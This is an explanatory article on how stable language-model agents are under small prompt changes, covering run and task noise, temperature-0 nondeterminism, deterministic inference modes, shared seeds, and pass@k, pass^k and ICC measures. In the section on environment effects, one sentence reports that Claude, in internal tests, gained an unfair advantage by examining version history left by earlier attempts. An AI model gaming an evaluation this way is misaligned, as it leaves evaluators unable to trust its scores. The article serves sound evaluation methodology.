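# Measuring how stable language-model agents are under small prompt changes

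## What a comparison with and without a prompt change can show

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools or acting in an environment such as a web browser or a code repository. Researchers usually test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a check at the end of each, and report its success rate, the share of tasks it solved. That rate often shifts when someone slightly rewords the agent's instructions, but it also shifts when the same agent repeats the benchmark with nothing changed. Measuring how sensitive an agent is to wording therefore requires separating these two kinds of shift.

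### Agents, runs and scores

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, developers put a program around it, called the scaffold, which supplies the prompt and the tools and runs the loop of actions and observations. Many papers call this program the "harness". *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) defines it as the program that controls what input the model receives, which tools it can call and when the work continues. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that any test of an agent tests the scaffold and model together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) goes further and defines an agent as a model–scaffold pair. By that definition, the same model in another scaffold is another agent, and its score may differ.

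To book a flight, for example, the model reads the request and writes a search command. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text in front of the model, which then writes its next command. This repeats until the model stops. The full sequence of model outputs and environment replies is called the trajectory. Since each step builds on the earlier ones, a different search at the start can lead to a different booking at the end. A grader then checks the result. In Anthropic's version of this example, it checks whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent says in its last message.

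A run is one pass through a task or a whole benchmark. If an agent solves 43 of 50 tasks in a run, its success rate for that run is 86%. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers run the agent once per task and publish the resulting success rate.

Two settings, the temperature and the seed, affect what happens on a second run. At each point in its output, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software then picks one. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures give less likely tokens more of a chance. Above temperature 0, the software picks using a random-number generator. The seed is the number that starts the generator, and the same seed yields the same series of random draws. An environment can also have its own seed, for instance to set the starting conditions of a task.

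### Small changes to a prompt

A prompt perturbation is a small change to the prompt that leaves the task and its correct outcome unchanged. One example is a paraphrase. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that a customer service agent should do the same thing for "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Formatting changes are even smaller. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) produced them by doubling or deleting spaces, randomly flipping the case of letters and adding stray punctuation.

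A persona prefix is text in front of the task that gives the model an identity or role, such as "You are a meticulous expert." *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) describes persona prompting as a standard way of shaping what language models do in social simulations, personalised dialogue and assigning roles for a task. Unlike an extra space, a persona prefix is usually meant to change the model's behaviour, but it still counts as a perturbation if the correct outcome of the task stays the same.

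Concern about such edits predates agents. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) notes in its literature review that Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning, and that Llama-2-70B-chat scored more than 45 points lower on its worst prompt than on its best. Gaps that large are obvious without statistics, but those results came from older models. Rabanser and colleagues more recently tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two agent benchmarks. Most of the models coped well with failing tools, but their sensitivity to superficial paraphrases varied substantially. When a gap is only a few points, it is hard to tell whether the wording contributed to it.

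### An invented example: 43 tasks against 46

Suppose a tester runs an agent on 50 tasks and the agent solves 43. The tester then adds "You are a meticulous expert." to the start of every task and runs the same 50 again, and the agent solves 46. The success rate has risen from 86% to 92%, and the tester wants to know whether the added sentence helped.

It may have. But there are at least six candidates for what produced those three extra tasks, and several can act at once.

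Sampling is the most familiar reason that results can differ between runs even without a prompt change. At a temperature above 0, the model makes new random choices in each run, whether or not the prompt has changed. Anthropic's guide explains that an agent may have a 90% chance of passing one task and a 50% chance of passing another, so it can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Small numerical differences in the servers' computation can have the same effect even at temperature 0. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, used temperature 0 in two runs whose first attempts had identical conditions, and 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail.

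The environment can also affect the result, for example if a website responds slowly during one run or a program runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the computing resources available to the agent, keeping the Claude model, the scaffold and the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks fixed. The most generous setup scored six points above the strictest one, which equals the whole gap in the example. Leftovers from earlier runs can matter too. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history that previous attempts had left behind. If the tester in the example ran the prefixed tasks second without cleaning the machines, the order of the runs alone might explain the improvement.

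All three causes produce run noise, which is variation in the score when the same agent repeats the same tasks. The amount of run noise differs greatly between agents and benchmarks. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran five times on the same 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work on a desktop computer. Four runs scored 91.6% and one scored 87.6%. The agent earned full credit on 42 tasks in every run and never earned it on six others. It succeeded at each of the remaining two tasks in four of the five runs, and the scores imply that it failed both in the same run.

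*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found much less stable results when it repeated one mid-range configuration five times. Of 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 had mixed results. Run noise comes from these borderline tasks, so an agent with many of them will have a less stable score. Failures can be more repeatable than successes, as in *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery. On further attempts, two of its agents succeeded in only 49 of 70 cases where their first attempt had succeeded, and in 16 of 250 where it had failed.

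A gap of three tasks would be larger than any difference between the five GPT-6 Astra runs, but unremarkable for an agent whose results on half its tasks vary from run to run. The totals alone, 43 and 46, don't show which situation applies.

The choice of tasks could also explain the difference. The 50 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the tester might have chosen, and another 50 of equal quality would have given somewhat different totals. This variation is task noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls it data noise, and calls run noise prediction noise. In an example from the paper, model A gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Suppose both models answer every question the same way each time, so there is no run noise. B is still not reliably better, because a fresh draw of 100 questions would typically move a model's total by about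 five.

The prefix may really have helped the agent solve three more of the 50 tasks, on every repeat, and still not help with the next 50. Repeated runs reduce the effect of run noise on the average, but not that of task noise. Someone who cares only about these 50 tasks can ignore task noise, as Wang acknowledges, but benchmarks are usually meant to represent a wider kind of work.

If the prefix caused the difference, either its content or its mere presence could be responsible, since any added sentence makes the prompt longer and changes what comes before the task. A remark about the weather might have produced the same three-task difference. In that case, the agent is sensitive to having something in front of its task, and the word "expert" made no difference. The tester has learned something about personas only if the content of the sentence mattered. One run with the prefix and one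 without it cannot distinguish these two possibilities from each other, or either of them from noise.

### Three questions that one comparison runs together

Calling an agent "stable under prompt changes" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

**Does the prompt change alter the average score?** Most comparisons are meant to answer this question. The relevant average is over many runs, and the scores of 43 and 46 each come from a single run. A tester who wants to draw conclusions beyond the 50 tasks also needs the average over other tasks of the same kind.

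**Does it change individual outcomes while the average stays the same?** A total score doesn't show which tasks the agent passed. In the example, the agent failed seven tasks without the prefix and four with it. Three failures may have become successes with no other changes. But all seven failures could also have become successes while four former successes failed, for a total of eleven changed tasks. If both runs had scored 43, as many as fourteen tasks could have changed without affecting the score.

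Changes in individual answers can cancel out in the average. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model called Jev 1.14 answered 1,700 multiple-choice questions with the options in their original order and then in reverse. The reversal turned 113 right answers wrong and 120 wrong answers right. The number of right answers rose by seven, which raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so someone who saw only the two averages would have concluded that option order hardly mattered.

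Counting changed outcomes is not enough either, because outcomes can change without any edit, as the 113 flipped tasks in *WatchPoint* show. The count needs to be compared with how many outcomes change when the same prompt is rerun. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) makes this comparison for a language model that judges other models' answers, rather than for an agent, using its default instructions and seven variants. Some variants barely changed the overall score, but only 162 of 496 judged prompts kept the same verdict under all seven variants, and 30 changed under every one. The variants also changed more verdicts than a rerun of the default instructions did, even where the judge had no clear preference to begin with, and this difference ties the changes to the instructions.

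Adding a prefix to the prompt could make an agent less consistent from run to run without changing its average score. Imagine two agents that both average 43 out of 50. The first solves the same 43 tasks in every run, so its total never changes. The second has an 86% chance of solving each task, so its total is typically two or three tasks above or below 43, and any two of its runs disagree on about twelve tasks. Rabanser and colleagues make the same criticism of accuracy in general, which doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

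Consistency is also separate from which tasks succeed. A prefix could cause seven different tasks to fail, but if the same seven failed on every run, the agent would be exactly as repeatable as before. Rabanser and colleagues test the two properties separately. They measure consistency by running each task five times under identical conditions, and what they call prompt robustness by comparing accuracy on paraphrased instructions with accuracy on the originals. Because their robustness measure compares averages, it would miss changes that cancel out. The tester with 43 and 46 ran each condition only once, and measuring consistency takes repeated runs both with and without the prefix.

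### Errors in both directions

If the totals had been reversed, with 46 without the prefix and 43 with it, the tester might have reported that an expert persona harms the agent. If chance produced the gap, that report would be a false alarm, and it could lead a team to drop a harmless phrase or other researchers to try to explain an effect that does not exist. Such mistakes are easy to make with only a few runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared agent–model pairings rather than prompts, and when they used three runs of each pairing, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the highest and lowest scores from ten identical runs of an agent on 500 programming tasks could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and they warn that a rise from 31% to 33% may be due to luck.

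The opposite error, missing a real effect, gets less attention, probably because it produces no finding to argue about. Suppose the prefix makes the agent fail three more tasks in 50. With enough run noise, a single comparison will quite often show no loss, or even a gain, and the tester will record the agent as stable. Over 10,000 requests of the same kind, that six-point loss is 600 additional failures. If a test could not have detected a loss of this size, a result of "no difference" is weak evidence that the agent is stable.

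Measuring the noise can also strengthen a finding. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark in which language models operate particle physics software, had found that models did better when they could give instructions in a structured form than when they had to write the software's native syntax. Across five repeats of the full suite on each of ten model deployments, average scores typically varied by little more than one point out of 100. This variation was too small to explain the advantage of structured instructions, but large enough that two deployments differing by only one or two passed tasks could not be reliably ranked.

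## What deterministic decoding controls and what it leaves open

Setting the temperature to 0 is meant to stop a model's random choices from changing an agent's score between runs, but the model often still produces different outputs for the same prompt. If a tester runs the agent once with a persona prefix and once without it, the prefix may not be the cause of any difference in score. Even with software that guarantees identical outputs for identical prompts, the difference between two prompts can still be due to chance.

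### From scores to a chosen token

A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For a token i with score zᵢ, at temperature T, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the scores, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token. Suppose an agent is about to write a command and only three tokens have a realistic chance: "search" with a score of 2.0, "open" with 1.5 and "ask" with 0.

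| Temperature | "search" | "open" | "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | about 0% |

To sample from these probabilities, software can divide the range from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and select the token whose segment contains a random number. At temperature 1, "search" covers the range from 0 to 0.574 and "open" covers the next segment, up to 0.922, so a draw of 0.60 selects "open". At temperature 0.5, the same draw selects "search" because its segment extends past 0.60.

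Other methods give the same probabilities. SGLang is an inference engine, a program that runs language models and answers requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang can add random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. It computes the noise from the seed, so the same input and seed always yield the same token.

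As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the leading token approaches 100%. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score, whether that token leads by 0.0001 or by 0.5. It draws no random number, so the seed has no effect.

### Why temperature 0 can still give different outputs

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models run in, is about this coarse. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which BF16 stores as 1.0.

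Every token score is the result of many long sums, and the order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the mechanism. A server processes requests from different users together in a batch. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), divide the work differently for different batch sizes. When a batch is too small to give every GPU core whole sums to compute, a kernel may split one sum across several cores and then add the partial results. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. On a shared server, the tester cannot see or control how many other requests arrive at the same moment.

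When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would also give the same answers. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that language models' outputs vary because a GPU's many cores may finish their work in an unpredictable order, and it quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example of this mistake. The disagreement doesn't affect the measurements of Yuan and colleagues, who deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware.

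Besides batch size, the rounding can depend on whether the server reuses stored intermediate results for text it has already processed, and on whether it splits a long prompt into pieces. *Vosti* (2026), which specifies what a deterministic engine has to guarantee, argues that the scheduler, the stored results and the kernels must all behave consistently, because a fault in any of them can change the output. This matters for agents because a scaffold usually sends the model a growing history at every step, and the server may still have all, some or none of that history stored.

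Rounding errors are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two answers to the same question. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" and continued from different text.

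### From changed words to changed scores

Thinking Machines Lab measured how often outputs split in this way. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the distinct texts, so most of the variety came from later splits.

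The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the company's explanation, at least for that server and model.

A model's wording can change without changing its score. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two models at temperature 0 on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. They changed only the server load, from eight requests at a time to 64 and then to all problems at once. One model's text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. The other model's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16. Neither model's accuracy moved by more than 0.3 percentage points, because changes for the better and for the worse largely cancelled out.

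When outputs diverge, the difference is more likely to affect the result if the problem is hard and the answer is long. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, always at temperature 0, in twelve setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve setups. The length of its answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

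The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract is a standard deviation, not the gap between the best and worst setup. For twelve values with a standard deviation of 9.15 points, that gap must be more than 17 points. But each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can shift the score a lot. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than two points on AIME'24.

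Higher precision removed most of the variation. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 was the same in all twelve setups. Of the 500 problems, 99.6% had at least two different outputs in BF16, compared with 5.8% in FP32 according to the appendix (the main text gives 2.2%). But FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept differing outputs below 3.4%.

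None of these experiments tested an agent. An agent's steps build on one another, so results for single answers don't necessarily apply to agent scores at temperature 0.

### Deterministic modes in inference engines

Testers who run a model on their own machines can now request identical outputs. SGLang has offered a deterministic mode since September 2025, built on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels. In LMSYS's tests, running a prompt 50 times produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and always one in deterministic mode. vLLM has a similar mode, which is still in beta according to its *Batch Invariance* documentation. An earlier version required NVIDIA H-series or B-series GPUs, but the mode now also supports older NVIDIA models and some AMD and Intel hardware. Both engines can also produce repeatable outputs above temperature 0 if the request includes a seed.

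The main drawback is slower decoding. In Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration, a job that vLLM normally finished in 26 seconds took 55 seconds in deterministic mode, and 42 after the company improved one of the kernels. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Those tests used a small model on a single GPU. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs with realistic traffic. Depending on the load, deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as normal mode in SGLang, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM. Their own system, Detent, selects faster kernels in a fixed way and stayed within about 4% to 17% of normal speed.

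Lost throughput helps explain why shared servers rarely offer determinism. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for determinism can force the whole batch through slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. *CoRun* (2026) reports a loss of up to 74% from batch-invariant kernels.

The guarantee also has limits. Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, so the same model on a different number of GPUs may answer differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that Thinking Machines Lab's kernels remove variation within a device but still depend on the GPU's architecture. Another laboratory may therefore be unable to reproduce a deterministic result exactly. Deterministic mode also does not always work as advertised. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another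 request in the batch used different sampling settings. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the developer monishver11 describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on one type of GPU even with batch invariance on. It is worth sending a few prompts repeatedly under varying load before relying on the mode.

According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the engine uses seed 42 unless the request specifies another. A tester who runs five repeats in deterministic mode without changing the seed gets the same model outputs each time, even at temperature 0.8. If the environment is also stable, the five scores will be identical and the run noise will appear to be zero.

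### When the provider sets the temperature

Users of commercial models may be unable to choose deterministic decoding. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature. The model also lacks top_k, which restricts sampling to a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top_p, which restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Users also can't fix the amount of reasoning, because the only reasoning mode is adaptive and they can no longer set a token budget for it.

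OpenRouter ignores these settings, so a tester may set the temperature to 0 in a configuration file while the model samples as usual. A paper based on that file would misreport the method.

Even models from the same company differ in which sampling settings they accept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts a temperature or a top_p value but not both, according to Anthropic's migration guide. Anthropic's *Release notes* from November 2026 mention requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with non-default values of temperature, top_p or top_k, which implies that this model still accepts them. Comparing several models "at temperature 0" may therefore be impossible, and a tester has to check the documentation for each version. Even where a provider accepts a temperature or a seed, these settings don't control the load on its servers.

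### A repeatable difference can still be a chance difference

Suppose the tester has solved all these technical problems, so the engine is deterministic, the environment resets perfectly, and the agent takes the same steps whenever it gets the same prompt. On one task, the agent fails without the prefix and succeeds with it every time the tester repeats the comparison. This result alone doesn't show that the prefix made the agent better at the task.

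Repeated runs under deterministic decoding show only that each prompt leads to one fixed trajectory. Adding a prefix changes the input, which shifts the token scores. Where two tokens had nearly equal scores, the shift can change which one is chosen and send the agent along a different trajectory. The outcome may then differ for reasons unrelated to the prefix's meaning, and an extra space could have had the same effect.

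Suppose an agent has a 0.5 probability of solving a task, both with and without the prefix. Under deterministic decoding, repeated runs all end the same way, so this probability refers to trivial variations that the tester could equally well have used, such as another date in the prompt or a synonym in the instructions. Half of these variations lead to success, with or without the prefix, but the tester has tried only one for each prompt. If the two outcomes are independent, there is a 25% chance that the prefix seems to rescue the task and a 25% chance that it seems to ruin it. Rerunning the same two prompts will reproduce the result, but it won't show how often either prompt succeeds across the variations.

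On 50 tasks of this kind, about 25 would have different outcomes under the two prompts, and the gains and losses would rarely cancel. Each task adds a variance of 0.25 for each prompt, or 0.5 in all, so the difference between the total numbers of successes has a variance of 25. Its standard deviation is therefore five tasks, or ten percentage points, even though the prefix has no systematic effect. A prefix that raised the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.6 on every task would add five successes on average, which is no more than a typical chance difference.

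One sampled run per prompt would be just as uncertain as one deterministic run. But a tester who samples can discover the uncertainty by repeating the baseline runs, which will usually give a different total. Under deterministic decoding, the second baseline is identical to the first, so the tester sees no noise and may take a difference of a single task as proof of an effect. This agent would score as perfectly consistent on Rabanser and colleagues' measure, even though a stray word in the prompt could reverse half its results.

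Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K with Detent under two configurations, which added numbers in different orders. Both runs used the same prompts and problems, and decoding was deterministic. The model solved 1,233 problems in one configuration and 1,242 in the other. Each total should be the same on every rerun, so the nine-problem difference is repeatable, but there is no reason to think that one order of addition makes a model better at mathematics in general.

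If a company will run exactly these tasks with the same text on the same system, it should use the prompt that solved more of them under deterministic decoding. Few deployments are this fixed, because users phrase their requests differently, many prompts include the current date, and an update to the engine can change the rounding. A general claim, such as that expert personas help agents, has to hold across all of these changes.

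Deterministic runs can still provide evidence for a general claim if they cover enough tasks. Each task adds another pair of paths to compare, so chance gains and losses affect the average less as the number of tasks grows. Trying several wordings of each prompt helps for the same reason, but repeating the same wording on the same task only reproduces the earlier result.

### Sharing a seed across two prompts

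When testers sample with the same seed under both prompts to cancel the noise, the matching breaks down as soon as the two outputs differ. The method works well in many simulations. For example, an engineer comparing two layouts for a bank can test both with the same random series of customers, so a busy morning affects them equally.

In the example with three tokens at temperature 1, "search" covers the line from 0 to 0.574 without the prefix. If the prefix raises its probability slightly, "search" might cover 0 to 0.62. A shared draw of 0.30 then selects "search" in both runs, but a shared draw of 0.60 selects "open" without the prefix and "search" with it. After that, the agents have different contexts and soon get different replies from the environment. If the next draw is 0.45, it may select a file name in one run and a search term in the other. Unlike a busy morning, which means the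 same thing for both banks, a draw of 0.45 has no common meaning for these two choices. From this point on, the runs are about as unrelated as runs with different seeds.

The split is likely to come early. Yuan and colleagues collected twelve outputs for each AIME'24 problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, using the same prompt each time. The outputs agreed for only 46 tokens on average before rounding differences alone made them diverge. A persona prefix usually changes the token scores by much more than rounding does, and an agent's trajectory can run to many thousands of tokens.

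A shared seed is more useful when the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, because no later text can diverge. For agents, it does no harm but helps little. LMSYS's guarantee applies to the same input with the same seed, so it does not cover a prompt with an added prefix.

### Choosing between temperature 0 and the deployed settings

Temperature 0 has practical advantages. If the engine is truly deterministic, repeating a prompt adds no information, so the tester can run it once and spend the money saved on more tasks or wordings. Debugging is also easier. If an agent deletes the wrong file, a developer can replay the same trajectory, change the scaffold and check whether the fault disappears. Some products also run at temperature 0, so testing them at another setting would not measure the agent people use.

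For an agent that will sample in use, the relevant score is its average over runs at the deployed settings. The path it takes at temperature 0 may be atypical. An agent could solve a task in 70% of sampled runs and still fail it every time at temperature 0, because a slightly more probable first step leads to a dead end. Sampling also lets the tester estimate the run noise and reduce it by averaging, since each new seed produces another trajectory.

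Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs if the budget allows it, and using FP32 for a single run at temperature 0. Their results support the advice. For the reasoning model whose accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across setups at temperature 0, the standard deviation was 1.7 points when accuracy was averaged over 16 sampled runs and 0.4 points over 64. The comparison is not exact, because the sampled runs covered six setups instead of twelve, but the improvement is large and required no change in numerical precision.

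Sampling is therefore usually the better choice for measuring how a prompt affects an agent that will sample in deployment. A tester who controls the server can still make sampling reproducible by switching on deterministic mode, keeping the deployed temperature and giving each run its own seed, as SGLang's documentation suggests for getting varied but reproducible responses. The runs then vary as they would in deployment, and the tester can regenerate the model's outputs in any surprising trajectory, provided the environment returns the same observations.

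## How far identical agent runs disagree

Run noise varies so much between agents and benchmarks that testers have to measure it for their own agent and tasks instead of using a figure from another study. On one set of 500 programming tasks, identical runs differ by several percentage points even at temperature 0, while on some other benchmarks most tasks have the same outcome every time.

### Ten runs of six coding agents

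Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent tries to fix a reported problem in a software project and automated tests check the fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds and ran each of the six agents on all 500 tasks, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature its developers recommend. This produced 60,000 trajectories, averaging about 31 tool calls each.

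Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model, and DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training in programming. Devstral-2 is a larger model, also trained for programming. The researchers wrote one of the two scaffolds, nano-agent, themselves, so none of the models can have been trained with it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train that model. The table gives the average success rate over ten runs, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

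| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

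The gap between the best and worst of ten runs, 2.2 to 6.0 points, amounts to 11 to 30 tasks out of 500. This gap is usually about three times the standard deviation, but it tends to grow as testers add runs, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies. Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks, and with 50 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviations would be about three times as large.

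At temperature 0, the standard deviation was higher for four of the agents and unchanged for the other two, so temperature 0 clearly failed to remove the noise. The increase doesn't prove that temperature 0 adds noise, because a standard deviation calculated from only ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. The noise also appeared on more than one server, since the researchers ran two of the models on their own machines and reached Devstral-2 through its developer's service.

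Temperature also affected how many tasks some agents solved. With nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0, but 20.4% at temperature 0. With R2E-Gym, its solve rate fell by 15 points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. The other two models' solve rates changed by less than two points.

For DeepSWE-preview, then, the two settings measure different quantities, and a persona prefix that helps at one temperature might not help at the other.

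The scaffold mattered even more for Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. Part of that gap may come from the tool-call limits, which were 500 per task in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym.

### Where two runs separate

To find out when identical runs part ways, Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token. If tₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the token at position k in run i, the first divergence between runs i and j is

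d(i, j) = min{k : tₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ ≠ tₖ⁽ʲ⁾}

which is the position of the first token that differs. With nano-agent, the median position for DeepSWE-preview was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0, counting from the end of the shared prompt. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Typically, less than 1% of the trajectory had passed. This helps explain why the noise at temperature 0 is no smaller. Greedy decoding delays the split by a few dozen tokens, but thousands more follow.

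In one example, the task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework, so that a program could loop over the pages of a long list. Qwen3-32B attempted this twice with nano-agent at temperature 0, and both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check".

In the first run, the agent then searched a single file, whose location it had assumed. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax, and the task failed. In the second run, the agent searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

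This pair is not enough to conclude that the word "check" made the second run succeed. The researchers chose the pair as an illustration, and many pairs that diverge just as early end with the same result. The measure also counts any difference in wording as a divergence, even if both agents then take exactly the same actions.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to show more variation because early differences have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they didn't compare tasks of different lengths. Both of their scaffolds kept the full conversation in the prompt. Many products summarise older parts of it instead, and summarising could add more variation.

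### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

Two measures, pass@k and pass^k, describe what happens when an agent gets several attempts at each task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If an agent attempts each of N tasks m times and succeeds cᵢ times on task i, the estimates are

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

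pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The first formula subtracts the share of possible selections that contain only failures, and the second counts the share that contain only successes.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 runs. The 10 runs form C(10, 2) = 45 pairs. Both runs fail in 6 pairs and both succeed in 15, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%.

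| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 87% | 33% |
| 3 | 97% | 17% |
| 5 | 100% | 2% |

Pass@5 is 100% because the agent failed only four times, so any five of its runs must include a success. Raising the 60% success rate to the fifth power would give 8% for pass^5, but this method overestimates the true probability on average.

Pass@k and pass^k differ only on tasks that the agent solved in some of its ten runs but not all. Pass@5 minus pass^5 is the share of tasks on which five attempts would be expected to disagree. Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, so five attempts would be expected to disagree on about 37% of tasks. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent at its recommended temperature, the figures were 76.2% and 49.1%, a gap of about 27 points.

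DeepSWE-preview's best-case and worst-case performance differ by 37 points, which contradicts the paper's introduction, where the largest such gap is 24.9 points. The results section gives 24.9 points as the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5.

If a persona prefix makes an agent try more varied approaches, pass@5 may rise and pass^5 may fall while the average success rate stays the same. A programmer who can test several proposed fixes and keep one that works might welcome this change, but an airline whose agent has to treat every customer correctly would not.

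### How much of the variation lies between tasks

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between runs of the same task:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between the tasks' success rates, and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same task. In the earlier example, both agents average 43 out of 50. The agent that solves the same tasks every time has an ICC of 1, because the task fully determines the outcome. The agent with an 86% chance of solving each task has an ICC of 0, because all its variation is noise between runs.

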